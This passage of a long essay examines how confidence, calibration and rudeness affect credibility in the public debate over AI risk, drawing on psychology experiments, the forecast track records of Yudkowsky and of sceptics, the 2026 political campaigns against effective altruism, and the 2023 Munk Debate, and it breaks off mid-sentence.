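In courtroom experiments, confidence helped a witness's credibility unless the witness made an error, in which case it hurt. *Courtroom confidence backfires when a witness makes an error* (Jarrett, 2007) describes two such experiments by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues. In the first, 48 students read a transcript about a theft on a campus. They found a witness who was absolutely sure more credible than one who admitted uncertainty. But they found the confident witness less credible in versions where the witness made an error about the time, saying the thief had left the victim's room an hour and a half earlier than the victim said. A prosecution witness who made this error after admitting uncertainty was as likely to produce a guilty verdict as a confident witness who made no error.

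*Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (2007) concludes that people infer how well a speaker's confidence matches their accuracy and use this to judge the rest of the testimony. In its second experiment, 103 people compared two witnesses who disagreed about a car accident. At first they believed the confident witness more. They believed the unconfident one more after learning that both witnesses had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day, which was unrelated to the accident. In later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney found that credibility depended on whether witnesses had been justified in believing what they said. An advocate or critic of AI safety who is confidently wrong about a minor point may therefore lose credibility on bigger ones, but a reasonable mistake should do less damage.

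Not every exposed error has this effect. Kennedy, Anderson and Moore (2013) found that overconfident people did not have lower status than accurate people, even after their groups saw how well everyone had performed. Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, suspected that the difference lay in how people expressed confidence. They asked participants to choose between a confident and a cautious partner for a task with a cash prize. In one condition, participants read what the candidates had said about their performance in a practice round. The confident man said he had done better than the vast majority, and the cautious man said he had probably scored below average. In the other condition, participants watched videos in which the candidates talked only about their backgrounds. The confident man stretched his arms over the neighbouring chairs and spoke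 firmly, while the cautious man hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants then learned that both men had scored below average.

| Experiment | How candidates showed confidence or caution | Chose the confident man before seeing the scores | Chose him afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 444 people guessing emotions from faces | In words | 68% | 40% |
| 444 people guessing emotions from faces | By posture and voice | 69% | 67% |
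| 201 people guessing ages from faces | In words | 59% | 36% |
| 201 people guessing ages from faces | By posture and voice | 69% | 66% |

An experiment with 311 participants, in which the candidates were women, produced the same interaction. Tenney and colleagues attribute the results to plausible deniability. The man in the video had never said he was good at the task, so nobody could prove him wrong. In a later experiment, the researchers tied a candidate's confident manner to a specific claim that turned out to be false, and his manner then counted against him.

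In the comparison between the written statements, the cautious man correctly predicted that he had scored below average. Participants who switched to him may therefore have been rewarding his accurate self-assessment rather than his modesty. This still supports the claim that audiences value calibration, but it doesn't show that they would prefer a cautious speaker who was wrong.

Whether overconfidence helps a speaker therefore depends on whether the audience learns that the speaker was wrong and can connect the error to something the speaker said. No audience could survive to see a prediction of extinction come true, or live long enough to see an assurance of permanent safety fully confirmed. Such claims may work like the confident posture in the videos, even though they are made in words. A person can be certain about AI's final outcome for decades without being shown to be wrong, which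 is what discredited the confident witness.

Price and Stone's results suggest that having the outcomes available may not be enough either, since people misjudged how often the advisers had been right. A witness whom the victim contradicts has plainly made a mistake, but noticing that a long series of 95% forecasts failed too often takes counting and attention. *Accuracy, Confidence, and Calibration* found that adults thought less of poorly calibrated informants but children of five and six did not, and that adults made less use of calibration when they had to do another task at the same time. People reading a quarrel about AI on their phones are probably distracted too. Confidence can also discourage checking. In another study, Moore and two colleagues found that the more confident an adviser was, the less interested people were in buying data about the adviser's performance.

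Advisers may not become more careful when listeners punish them for overconfidence. Van Zant (2021) found that advisers were more overconfident than people who made judgements in private, even after the people they advised had punished them for it. Advisers deliberately expressed more confidence when others would judge their competence and they stood to gain from looking competent. Public figures in the AI debate are nearly always in this position.

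### Whether experts persuade more by admitting doubt

Uma Karmarkar and Zakary Tormala reported in 2010 that, in experiments on consumer choices such as restaurants, non-experts were more persuasive when they sounded certain and experts were more persuasive when they sounded unsure. Their explanation was that people are surprised when an expert such as a food critic hesitates and pay closer attention, which makes good arguments more effective.

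Karmarkar and Tormala reported that experts are more persuasive when they express uncertainty, and non-experts when they express certainty. Other researchers repeated one of the experiments with a larger sample of 1,018 people and found no sign of this interaction. Certainty increased persuasion overall. The effect was 0.28 standard deviations for the expert and 0.10 for the non-expert, though the latter was not statistically significant.

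Even if the original finding had held up, it might not have applied to AI. Tormala told his business school, Stanford GSB (2010), that earlier studies had found certainty persuasive on matters with a correct answer, such as what a witness saw, and that the pattern he observed applied to more subjective matters, such as taste. Whether AI will cause a catastrophe has a correct answer, although nobody can currently check it.

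Audiences can also reward intellectual humility, which means recognising that one's beliefs might be wrong. Jonah Koetke and colleagues ran five studies, with 2,034 participants, on how people respond to it in scientists. Participants trusted a scientist more, and believed the research more, when a description presented the scientist as intellectually humble rather than as lacking humility. The topics included medicine, psychology and climate science.

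These results are compatible with the finding that certainty persuades, because a speaker can be humble without being unsure. A climate scientist can be 95% confident and still say what evidence would change that figure. But in most of these experiments, researchers told participants whether the scientist was humble. In a live argument, a speaker has to show humility, and an opponent may quote any admission of doubt as a sign of weakness. The experiments also compared the humble scientist with one who lacked humility, so the results partly reflect how much people dislike arrogance.

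### Whether near-certainty about AI can be justified

Some evidence warrants extreme probabilities. Goldman calculates that ten independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 4, combine to a ratio of about a million, which moves an outsider from even odds to 99.9999% confidence. Staying near 50% after that is as serious a mistake as being certain without evidence.

People can also be sure of an outcome without knowing how it will come about. Yudkowsky often makes this point with chess. A novice playing the best chess program can safely predict that it will win, but cannot predict its moves, because anyone who could would play as well as the program. He thinks a conflict between humanity and a superintelligence would be similar. His critics can answer that confidence about chess comes from a huge number of past games, whereas nobody has observed a superintelligence. The comparison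 also assumes that there would be a conflict, which is much of what the two sides disagree about.

Advocates who are nearly certain of doom often describe their case as disjunctive, meaning that any one of several failures would cause disaster. If there were five independent ways to fail, each with a 50% chance, humanity would have only a 3% chance of avoiding them all. Violet Hour, a writer on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that each of these ways to fail is itself a chain of assumptions. For example, the claim that doom is highly likely if humanity has less than 20 years to prepare for AGI assumes, among other things, that alignment is not fairly easy and that no competent research culture is working on it. If a path to disaster needs five independent assumptions and each is 90% likely, the path is only 59% likely.

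A similar test applies to near-certainty that AI is safe. Someone who is 99% sure that AI will not destroy humanity in the next 50 years must think the average risk is no more than about 0.02% a year. If the risk were 1% a year, humanity's chance of surviving all 50 years would be about 61%. A critic who expects good engineering to keep the risk down to about 0.02% must believe it will work every year, in every laboratory able to build a dangerous system.

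Both sides also have to allow for a flaw in their reasoning. An argument about the future can be a good reason for belief without any experiment behind it, but a speaker's confidence in the conclusion should reflect the chance that the argument is wrong. Suppose an advocate has an argument that makes doom 99% likely if it is sound, thinks there is an 80% chance that it is sound, and would otherwise put the risk at 30%. The advocate's overall estimate should be

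0.8 × 0.99 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.85

Now suppose a critic has an argument that reduces the risk to 0.1% if it is sound, is also 80% sure of it, and would otherwise put the risk at 10%. The critic's estimate should be

0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.021

The advocate's estimate falls from 99% to 85%, and a government would probably act much the same on either figure. The critic's estimate rises from 0.1% to about 2%, which is twenty times as high and may be enough to change policy. The possibility of a flawed argument therefore matters more for critics with near-zero estimates than for advocates with very high ones.

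### The 2023 charge against Yudkowsky

In August 2023 a philosophy student who writes as omnizoid posted *Eliezer Yudkowsky Is Frequently, Confidently, Egregiously Wrong* on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum. Omnizoid had once read Yudkowsky "religiously" and still credited him with raising the alarm about AI, but complained that he sounded convincing on subjects omnizoid didn't know well, such as quantum physics, and was almost always wrong on familiar ones. The post quotes two admirers, Brian Tomasik and Scott Alexander, who also find Yudkowsky overconfident, and repeats Ben Garfinkel's list of failed technology forecasts, but most of it deals with three philosophical questions.

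The first is about zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary beings physically identical to people but without consciousness. Some philosophers argue that if such beings are possible, consciousness is not purely physical. Yudkowsky treated this argument as a defence of epiphenomenalism, the view that consciousness has no effects, and attacked that view. David Chalmers, who defends the zombie argument, replied that he accepted the possibility of zombies but did not favour epiphenomenalism. Someone can think that consciousness moves our bodies and still imagine a world in which something unconscious moves them in the same way. Yudkowsky answered that each view logically implies the other. A commenter with a doctorate in the philosophy of consciousness agreed that Yudkowsky was mistaken, but thought the error was quite subtle and said that undergraduates make far worse ones. The commenter also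 thought Yudkowsky was far too confident. Yudkowsky had given the verdict "Too slow!" and cited the continuing debate about zombies as a reason not to read most philosophers.

Omnizoid's second example is functional decision theory, which Yudkowsky developed with Soares. Under this theory, you should choose as if you were settling what your decision procedure does everywhere it runs, including inside a simulation of you. The philosopher William MacAskill tested it with a case in which you must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb, and taking the right box costs $100. A predictor who is almost never wrong simulated your choice and put the bomb in the left box only because she predicted that you would take the right one. Under the theory, you should take the left box and burn to death, because people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it.

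Omnizoid, who admitted knowing less about this subject, called the theory "totally bankrupt". Several commenters thought omnizoid had missed its point, which is to do well across all the situations in which the same procedure runs. The commenter with the doctorate pointed out that Soares had co-written a defence of the theory in *The Journal of Philosophy*, one of the field's best journals. Most specialists reject the theory, but this is a better example of an unpopular view than of overconfidence.

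The third example is the strongest. Yudkowsky had argued on Facebook that pigs are almost certainly not conscious, because consciousness requires a kind of self-reflection that they lack. Omnizoid replied with evidence that mammals share the brain structures and activity that accompany consciousness in humans. When someone told Yudkowsky that nearly all experts disagreed with him, he described what he expected their research to show ("Look, pigs have it too") and explained why it would not persuade him. If he had not read the research, he had no good reason to be so sure it was weak. The opinion itself isn't absurd, since some serious philosophers have doubted that animals are conscious, and even Omnizoid was only 92% confident that almost all mammals are.

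None of this shows that Yudkowsky is "frequently" wrong. Suppose a writer publishes 200 opinions, is 95% sure of each, and is perfectly calibrated. On average, ten of them will be wrong, and a critic who looks for mistakes can easily fill a long post with three. To show that Yudkowsky is overconfident in general, omnizoid would have needed to check a random sample of his claims, or all his claims on some subject, and count how many were false. This is hard to do in philosophy because experts still disagree about the answers, and one commenter wished that omnizoid had caught Yudkowsky making a mistake about carpentry instead.

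### Yudkowsky's reply and the order of criticism

Yudkowsky replied on the Effective Altruism Forum. He first disputed a passage about the brain's energy efficiency that omnizoid had quoted from another critic, Jacob Cannell. He then defended his essay on zombies, saying he had never thought philosophers openly claimed that zombies prove epiphenomenalism, only that they were confused about what the thought experiment shows. Omnizoid replied by quoting the passage where Yudkowsky had called epiphenomenalism "the standard term" for the position.

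Yudkowsky criticised omnizoid's conduct only after answering two of the post's points. The post had opened with personal attacks before supporting them, which he called a violation of "basic epistemic conduct". He wrote that a critic who has to make such attacks should put them after the points that justify them. He declined to answer the rest of the post, and said that readers could take the errors he had shown as evidence that the remainder was no better. Omnizoid had made the same kind of inference about him, from a few mistakes to his general reliability. Yudkowsky had at least taken the points in order, which makes cherry-picking harder, but two points, one of them Cannell's, are a small sample.

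Zack Davis, another LessWrong writer, denied that putting arguments before personal attacks was a rule about finding the truth. Writers often state a conclusion before defending it, and Davis thought Yudkowsky had done so himself in a 2007 essay attacking the biologist Stephen Jay Gould. *Actually, "personal attacks after object-level arguments" is a pretty good rule* (2023) defended Yudkowsky by arguing that more people read the beginning of an article than the end. If the insults come first, some readers will see nothing else and may think less of the target without having seen any evidence. Davis agreed that the rule was good writing advice but thought readers who stop early have themselves to blame. Another commenter warned that someone who invents rules of conduct can use any breach as an excuse not to answer critics.

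The order in which a critic presents points affects outsiders who skim, though not whether the points are true. In this post, Omnizoid asked such readers to accept a damning verdict based on long arguments about consciousness and decision theory that few would finish. Omnizoid conceded part of this, adding a note on 27 August that the tone "was not ideal" and changing much of the post. Forum votes had swung sharply after Yudkowsky commented. His defender thought he had persuaded people, while the commenter who distrusted his rule thought his supporters had rallied to him.

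### When a charge of overconfidence is an argument

Accusing someone of overconfidence is a real argument when the critic identifies a claim, shows how sure the speaker was, and explains why the evidence doesn't support that much certainty. The passage about pigs comes close. Citing a poor record on similar claims would also count. But the accusation replaces an argument when the critic uses it to conclude that the claim is false. If only 80% of the claims that someone calls 99% certain come true, that person is overconfident, but a listener who knows nothing else should still treat the next such claim as about 80% likely.

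The accusation also doesn't count against people who reached the same conclusion for other reasons. Omnizoid said little about AI, calling it outside their expertise, and mostly quoted Cannell on it. Anyone who believed in the danger only because Yudkowsky did should be less sure of it after reading the post, but its three philosophical examples are irrelevant to someone convinced by Russell's coffee robot.

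## Reputation: who pays for rudeness and for error

Omnizoid attacked Yudkowsky's reputation for being right, and Yudkowsky responded by attacking omnizoid's reputation for behaving well. A person can lose one of these reputations and keep the other. In the experiment about vocabulary software, rudeness damaged the two scientists' reputation for decency much more than their reputation for expertise. People also get a reputation from belonging to a respected group, such as a university, and this matters most when the audience has never heard of them.

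AI safety researchers disagree about how respected their field is. In Transformer, a publication about AI, Celia Ford argued that researchers worried about existential risk had built their own institutions and perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. One reader, who wrote as an outsider, agreed that research without peer review loses the "inherited legitimacy of academia" and found it hard to trust laboratories that judge their own safety. Other readers thought the criticism was out of date, and one said that most scholars at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, publish at a main conference. Nobody in the discussion had data on what outsiders think of the field.

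### What has to happen before an error costs anything

The LessWrong commenter who thought Critch gave LeCun "too much credit" feared that famous people can argue badly and lose nothing. For an error to damage someone's reputation for being right, the person must make a claim that others can check, somebody must check it, and the audience must hear the result. These chances multiply:

share of errors a listener hears about = P(checkable) × P(scored, if checkable) × P(listener hears, if scored)

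Suppose, for illustration, that 30% of a commentator's wrong claims are checkable, that somebody scores 20% of those, and that a typical listener hears of 10% of the scores. The listener then learns of 0.6% of the errors, or about one in 170. A commentator can lower that share further by being vague. For example, nobody can show that it is wrong to call AI "overhyped", because the claim has no deadline and no agreed measure.

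Scoring also misses part of the commenter's complaint. A person can reach a true conclusion by a terrible argument, or make a careful forecast that turns out wrong. A track record shows how often someone's conclusions turn out to be true, but not whether they answer objections.

*AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock met the same difficulty in the 1980s. Tetlock noticed that respected analysts with excellent credentials disagreed fundamentally about how the cold war was going, and wondered what the word "expert" could then mean. He then collected experts' forecasts and scored them. In the AI debate, volunteers have done most of this work.

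### Garfinkel's review of Yudkowsky

In 2022 Yudkowsky wrote an essay suggesting that humanity was almost certain to lose to AI and could only "die with dignity". Ben Garfinkel, an AI governance researcher, thought many people believed this simply because Yudkowsky had said it. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), Garfinkel reviewed Yudkowsky's older predictions and concluded that people should give his risk estimates no more weight than those of anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time. Garfinkel himself took the danger seriously, and put the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century at a low-to-mid single-digit percentage.

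| Date | What Yudkowsky expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Advanced nanotechnology by 2010, with human extinction as the default result | Neither |
| 2001 | His own small team would build an AI that surpassed humans, probably around 2008 or 2010 | It did not |
| 2008 | A few programmers with little computing power would find a key insight, and their AI would rewrite itself and take over | AI has advanced gradually, using huge amounts of computing power and data |

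The 2008 prediction comes from a debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky thought economic output might at some point grow by a factor of 10²⁰ in little more than a week, though only after the AI had nanotechnology. Hanson expected computing power and data to matter more, and later events have supported his view on that point. But Hanson also praised Cyc, an attempt to write common sense into a computer by hand, which Garfinkel calls a dead end.

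Garfinkel's other examples are less clear. Yudkowsky recalls putting the chance of doom at around 50% in the early 2010s, and Garfinkel thinks the arguments available then had too many gaps to support that figure. Garfinkel also criticised Yudkowsky for relying on coherence arguments, which start from a theorem that an agent whose choices are consistent in certain ways acts as if it were maximising a single score. Garfinkel thought this implied little about real AI systems, but after discussing the post with its critics, he said he might leave the coherence example out.

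Garfinkel himself called his examples of Yudkowsky's failures "cherry-picked" and predicted that a fuller list would make Yudkowsky look better. He later explained that he had wanted to show that a dramatic, overconfident belief had guided each stage of Yudkowsky's career. He used the examples that came to mind first, then realised he couldn't defend them as representative. We therefore can't infer from the list how often Yudkowsky is wrong, but we can use it to refute the claim, which Garfinkel said he kept hearing, that Yudkowsky's record is exceptionally good.

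Another objection is that Yudkowsky was about twenty when he made the nanotechnology prediction, and that anyone would look silly if critics dug up their high-school essays. Garfinkel replied that few people that age decide that a new technology will probably kill everyone within a decade, then found an organisation and spend years working on the problem. The prediction also closely resembles Yudkowsky's current one about AI. It is fair evidence that he tends to make dramatic forecasts, but weak evidence about what he knows about AI now, after more than twenty years to learn. Yudkowsky has disavowed everything he wrote before 2003, but Garfinkel remembers him apologising for having overlooked the alignment problem rather than for being too sure of his dates.

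Yudkowsky's defenders also pointed to his successes. He was among the first to take AI risk seriously, and people who once dismissed it, such as the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, changed their minds. One AI safety researcher wrote in the comments that "a mixed track record is the price of entry" for breaking new ground. The researcher thought that people with cleaner records mostly have them because they never said anything bold, and that readers should correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give his way of thinking a lot of weight.

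Garfinkel agreed that Yudkowsky was innovative but denied that this made his probabilities reliable. Someone can adopt an idea early because they see further than others or because they need less evidence to be convinced, and an outsider can't easily tell which. Someone can also win over colleagues without their prediction coming true.

The commenters also argued about whether the exact number matters. The researcher thought that halving Yudkowsky's confidence would rarely change which projects deserve money. Another commenter disagreed, giving the example of preventing pandemics that could end humanity. Such work makes a lasting difference only if AI doesn't kill everyone anyway. The commenter guessed that Yudkowsky puts the chance of doom from AI at 99.99%. At that figure the work matters in one future out of 10,000, while at 50% it matters in half of them and is 5,000 times as valuable.

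Yudkowsky's early errors met all the conditions for damaging his reputation among readers of the forum. He had made checkable claims, Garfinkel had assessed them, and the readers had learned the results. But nobody surveyed those readers before and after, so even in this case we don't know how much, if at all, his reputation suffered.

### How sceptics' claims about language models fared

Critics have made checkable claims too. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, forecast that AI would make dramatic progress in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". Todd (2026), in *AI wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, writes that in September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous questions worth a million dollars each, though formal validation could take several years. By October AI had solved hundreds of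 other important open problems.

Marcus was wrong, but so were many others. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a problem of this kind was about 2054. Todd, who is far more bullish than Marcus, gave it a 7% chance by the end of 2027. If the September result holds up and "pure fantasy" means roughly 0%, Marcus's Brier score is about 1 and Todd's is 0.86, only slightly better. The error is a reason to trust Marcus less about mathematics, but most of the people who build these systems made a similar one.

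Robert de Neufville, who writes about forecasting, claimed in 2025 that the best language models still couldn't compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) quoted this claim and told his readers it no longer held. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports contests between professional forecasters and teams of AI forecasting bots, where a score below zero means the bots did worse. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025, −1.25 in spring 2026 and −0.26 in summer 2026, which is statistically a tie (p = 0.935). De Neufville's claim was therefore probably true when he made it and out of date within a year. He now works with a company that makes AI forecasters, which gives him a reason to praise them, but Wilson's figures support him.

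Melanie Mitchell and the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan discussed similar limits in CITP's *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*. In one of their examples, a chatbot plays rock-paper-scissors and always goes first, so the human wins every round. When asked why, the chatbot suggests that the human must be good at reading robot minds. Anybody can repeat this test on a newer model. According to a note in the transcript, a newer technique for generating images has fixed another of their examples, but the broader problem, a lack of context, remains. That may be right, but it also means that a sceptic can lose one example after another without having to give up the general claim, just as an advocate can still expect the disaster after several predicted dates have passed.

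### Todd's scoring of experts, superforecasters and company leaders

In the same article, Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that AI progress was underestimated most by the general public and by superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

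| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32%, higher than most | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23%, well above average | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours; Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
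| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help by the end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The superforecasters had earned their reputation on other subjects, and their accuracy didn't carry over to AI. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to identify experts by their track records. But their misses are less serious than the number of them suggests, because they may have made one mistake that showed up on many questions. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether a recent acceleration in AI would last. It did, and this alone could have pushed several of these measures past the forecasts. The superforecasters and most other forecasters were also right that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

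Todd had an interest in the outcome, since he had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he also published his own misses. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives almost the opposite impression. By mid-August 2026 it had settled five forecasts and marked four as wrong, all of them overestimates of AI progress. The four included Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete and Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by 2025. The one forecast marked correct was that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

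The two results are compatible because the scorers chose different claims to score. The Ledger selects the "loudest public predictions", and people who expect sensational progress tend to be loud. Todd drew heavily on a panel whose members all answered the same questions, whether or not they had anything dramatic to say. A critic can therefore make the other camp look incompetent by accurately citing only the Ledger, and an advocate can do the same by citing only Todd.

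Some advocates have made their accuracy easy to judge. Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI advances to superintelligence during 2027, and included many figures that others could check. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress on those figures was about 65% as fast as they had described, and in July they raised this estimate to about 75%. At 65%, a development they expected after ten months would take about fifteen. They publicly acknowledged that they had predicted faster progress than occurred, though Todd still counts the scenario among the most accurate forecasts.

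These results favour advocates who expected rapid progress over critics who expected AI to stall. They don't settle whether advanced AI would be dangerous, since LeCun could accept every number in Todd's table and still maintain that engineers will keep the systems under control.

### When one speaker's reputation affects others

Advocates often worry that one person's behaviour will discredit all of them. Garfinkel feared that near-certain predictions of doom would make the whole community look "irrational, cultish, or potentially even threatening". Researchers could measure this spillover by showing one group a speaker's article or interview, showing a similar group something else, and comparing how much each group trusts *other* advocates. Nobody appears to have done this for the cases that advocates argue about most.

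Yudkowsky's 2023 article in TIME is one of them. He wrote that nuclear powers should be "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to stop large training runs. Some readers took this as a call for nuclear strikes, as the LessWrong commenter did before rereading it. Others discussed the proposal on its merits. In one blog's comments, a reader predicted that the United States and China would both sign a treaty and then build hidden data centres. Another replied that the centres would be hard to hide from the other country's intelligence services.

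The LessWrong commenter's claim that Yudkowsky polarised people is an opinion, and it concerns only one man. Two months after the article, the heads of three leading laboratories signed the statement on extinction, so he hadn't made the subject too embarrassing for them. They may have welcomed a more respectable way to express the concern. Without a survey, there is no way to know whether the article drew more people towards the subject than it repelled.

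A member of the Effective Altruism Forum made a broader complaint, asking Yudkowsky to stop appearing in public because each appearance "hurts our cause". Yudkowsky had accepted $10,000 to debate an anonymous opponent, billed as the director of an AI laboratory, who interrupted, yelled and swore. The writer admitted that Yudkowsky may have seemed sane by comparison, but thought a respectable public figure would have declined the debate. The writer also objected to Yudkowsky's steampunk outfit and noted that he never finished high school.

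The only figure in the post came from a poll on a Reddit forum for fans of the podcaster Sam Harris, where 300 of 571 voters said people should not take Yudkowsky seriously. The voters were self-selected, and nobody had asked them the same question before he became well known. They were also judging Yudkowsky, not AI safety. A reader who disliked the post's tone agreed that he had done badly in another recent interview, where he seemed defensive and unprepared. The disappointment of two supporters is a reason to investigate the problem, but it doesn't show how large the problem is.

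### The advocate at NatCon

Geoffrey Miller, a psychology professor at the University of New Mexico who has long been active in AI safety circles, spoke in September 2025 at NatCon, a conference of national conservatives. According to a Verge report excerpted in *MAGA speakers at NatCon were mostly against AI*, he called for a holy war against AI developers as "traitors to our nation" and "apostates to our faith". He also berated another speaker, Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, telling him that people in the AI industry were mostly "globalist, secular, liberal, feminized transhumanists".

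LessWrong readers, many of them secular and liberal themselves, reacted badly to this. Miller replied that his critics hadn't heard or read the talk, which also covered extinction and the arms race with China. He argued that national conservatives had influence in Washington and that advocates should look for common ground with them. One critic doubted that such allies would last, since many of them objected to AI's political opinions rather than its dangers and might drop the matter if Donald Trump told them to. Miller asked how many Trump supporters the critic had talked to.

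Miller's posts on Twitter started another argument. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said that Miller had written hundreds of abusive posts, including one that called someone a "sociopathic ghoul". Habryka also accused him of calling for violence, but a reader who searched briefly found mostly posts in which Miller opposed it. Someone else searched for obscenities and found one among Miller's posts, which numbered about 80,000, and more among Habryka's, which were far fewer. Habryka answered that swearing is far less aggressive than what Miller had written. He was right that counting obscenities is a poor way to measure hostility, since "sociopathic ghoul" contains none. But Habryka had called a post and the people who shared it "completely insane", so his opponent was also right that he had been insulting.

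A year later, Sankar (2026) attacked the advocates in *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, comparing effective altruists who warn of doom to Lenin's revolutionary vanguard. He had enough reasons to write the essay without a grudge against Miller. He had already praised tech founders as heroes at NatCon before Miller confronted him, and his company sells AI.

### The attacks on effective altruism in September 2026

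Sankar's essay appeared on September 14, as the Trump administration began a campaign against the same movement. In *Behind the Trump administration's pro-AI meme campaign*, Gold (2026) reports that officials were casting effective altruists as the enemy. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism". In *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, Scribner (2026) quotes Trump's adviser David Sacks on a "Doomer Industrial Complex" and Trump as saying of the danger from AI that "the whole thing is a hoax."

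The timing suggests that the advocates' influence provoked the campaign more than their manners did. Altman, Amodei and other industry leaders had just called for slower development, and the administration wanted to prevent regulation. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric", but his colleagues mostly attacked the movement's ideas and its supposed threat to American dominance.

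The campaign shows that a group's reputation can attach to someone only loosely connected to it. *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes an effort to make Amodei the face of "doomerism". Many of Anthropic's early staff and funders had ties to effective altruism, but Scribner notes that Amodei has never identified as an effective altruist. Critics on the right accused effective altruists of holding the industry back. The movement also had critics on the left. In October, *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism* (Gyauch-Lewis, 2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite had embraced the movement as a justification for hoarding wealth.

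It is unclear whether any of this damaged the movement. Scribner writes that the fraud conviction of its most famous donor, Sam Bankman-Fried, had damaged it earlier, but gives no figures. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, suggests that the September campaign backfired, because opposition to AI seemed to grow after it started. The evidence is a Politico poll in which 63% of Americans said AI poses at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity, but one poll can't show a change. If an earlier poll had asked the same question, and each had about 1,000 respondents, the figures would need to differ by more than about four points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The question was also about AI, and people who fear it can still despise effective altruists.

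The November midterm elections provide firmer numbers, but they are no easier to interpret. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports losses for most Republicans backed by AI super PACs, groups that can spend unlimited money on campaigns. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, cites an exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Attacking effective altruists evidently didn't make opposition to the AI industry unpopular.

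But voters may not have been thinking about extinction. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, emphasises anger about data centres, and Gage counts 41 local ballot measures on them, 40 of which went against the industry. Democrats also did well generally, and groups that favoured safety or opposed the industry on populist grounds outspent the industry's supporters, $44.4 million to $27.9 million. None of these results measures what voters thought of effective altruism.

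### Standing inside the camp and outside it

A speaker who loses respect among outsiders by being hostile may gain it among allies. If so, the speaker has a reason to be hostile even when hostility harms the cause, because the allies are the ones who share the posts, buy the books and offer the next invitation. Miller's remarks at NatCon suited a conference where nearly every speaker distrusted the tech industry, and they offended readers on LessWrong. That fits the pattern, but nobody measured whether the NatCon audience respected him more for the insults or simply agreed with him about AI.

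Forum votes offer a little more evidence. Omnizoid posted the same attack on Yudkowsky to two forums almost simultaneously. A list of links under Garfinkel's post shows the attack with 47 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and −32 on LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded. LessWrong readers didn't reject all criticism of him, since a link to Garfinkel's much politer review had 29 points there. Omnizoid's tone and the quality of the arguments may each explain part of the difference. Garfinkel discussed forecasts and warned readers about how he had selected them, while omnizoid made confident claims about decision theory to an audience that knew the subject well.

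During the argument about Miller, one participant worried that insiders get the benefit of the doubt when they are rude and outsiders don't. Another replied that anyone who challenges one of the community's basic assumptions has to be painstakingly polite and answer the common objections in advance, or readers will dismiss the argument too quickly. If they are right, the same insult harms a newcomer more than an established member, and a community that punishes rudeness this way will hear less from the people most likely to notice its mistakes.

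## Debates and joint work as tests of expertise

Goldman's advice to notice who answers objections should be easier to follow at a staged debate than online, because the opponents are face to face and a moderator can ask them to reply. The most prominent such debate about AI risk took place in Toronto on June 22, 2023.

### The Munk Debate

According to Munk Debates' *Munk Dialogue on AI*, Bengio and Tegmark argued for the motion "AI research and development poses an existential threat" at a sold-out Roy Thomson Hall, and LeCun and Mitchell argued against it. Each speaker had six minutes to open and a short rebuttal. About 40 minutes of open discussion followed, then closing statements. The audience voted before and after, and the side that gained votes won, even if most people still disagreed with it.

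At the start of the debate, 67% supported the motion and 33% opposed it, and 92% said they might change their minds. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) gives the official result as a three-point swing against the motion, which makes the final vote 64% for and 36% against, and LeCun and Mitchell the winners. But the recording briefly shows 61% to 39%, and the blog Global Nerdy reported a four-point gain.

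The figures differ partly because the voting system failed. One person who attended said the voting page wouldn't load, and the organisers collected votes by email afterwards. The number of replies is unclear. If 500 randomly chosen audience members had replied, the margin of error would have been about four points, which is larger than the official swing, and people who answer an email after a debate aren't a random sample.

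A perfect count would still not have shown who argued better. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the side with more supporters has more to lose. Suppose both teams were equally persuasive, and the same share x of each side switched. The motion would then lose

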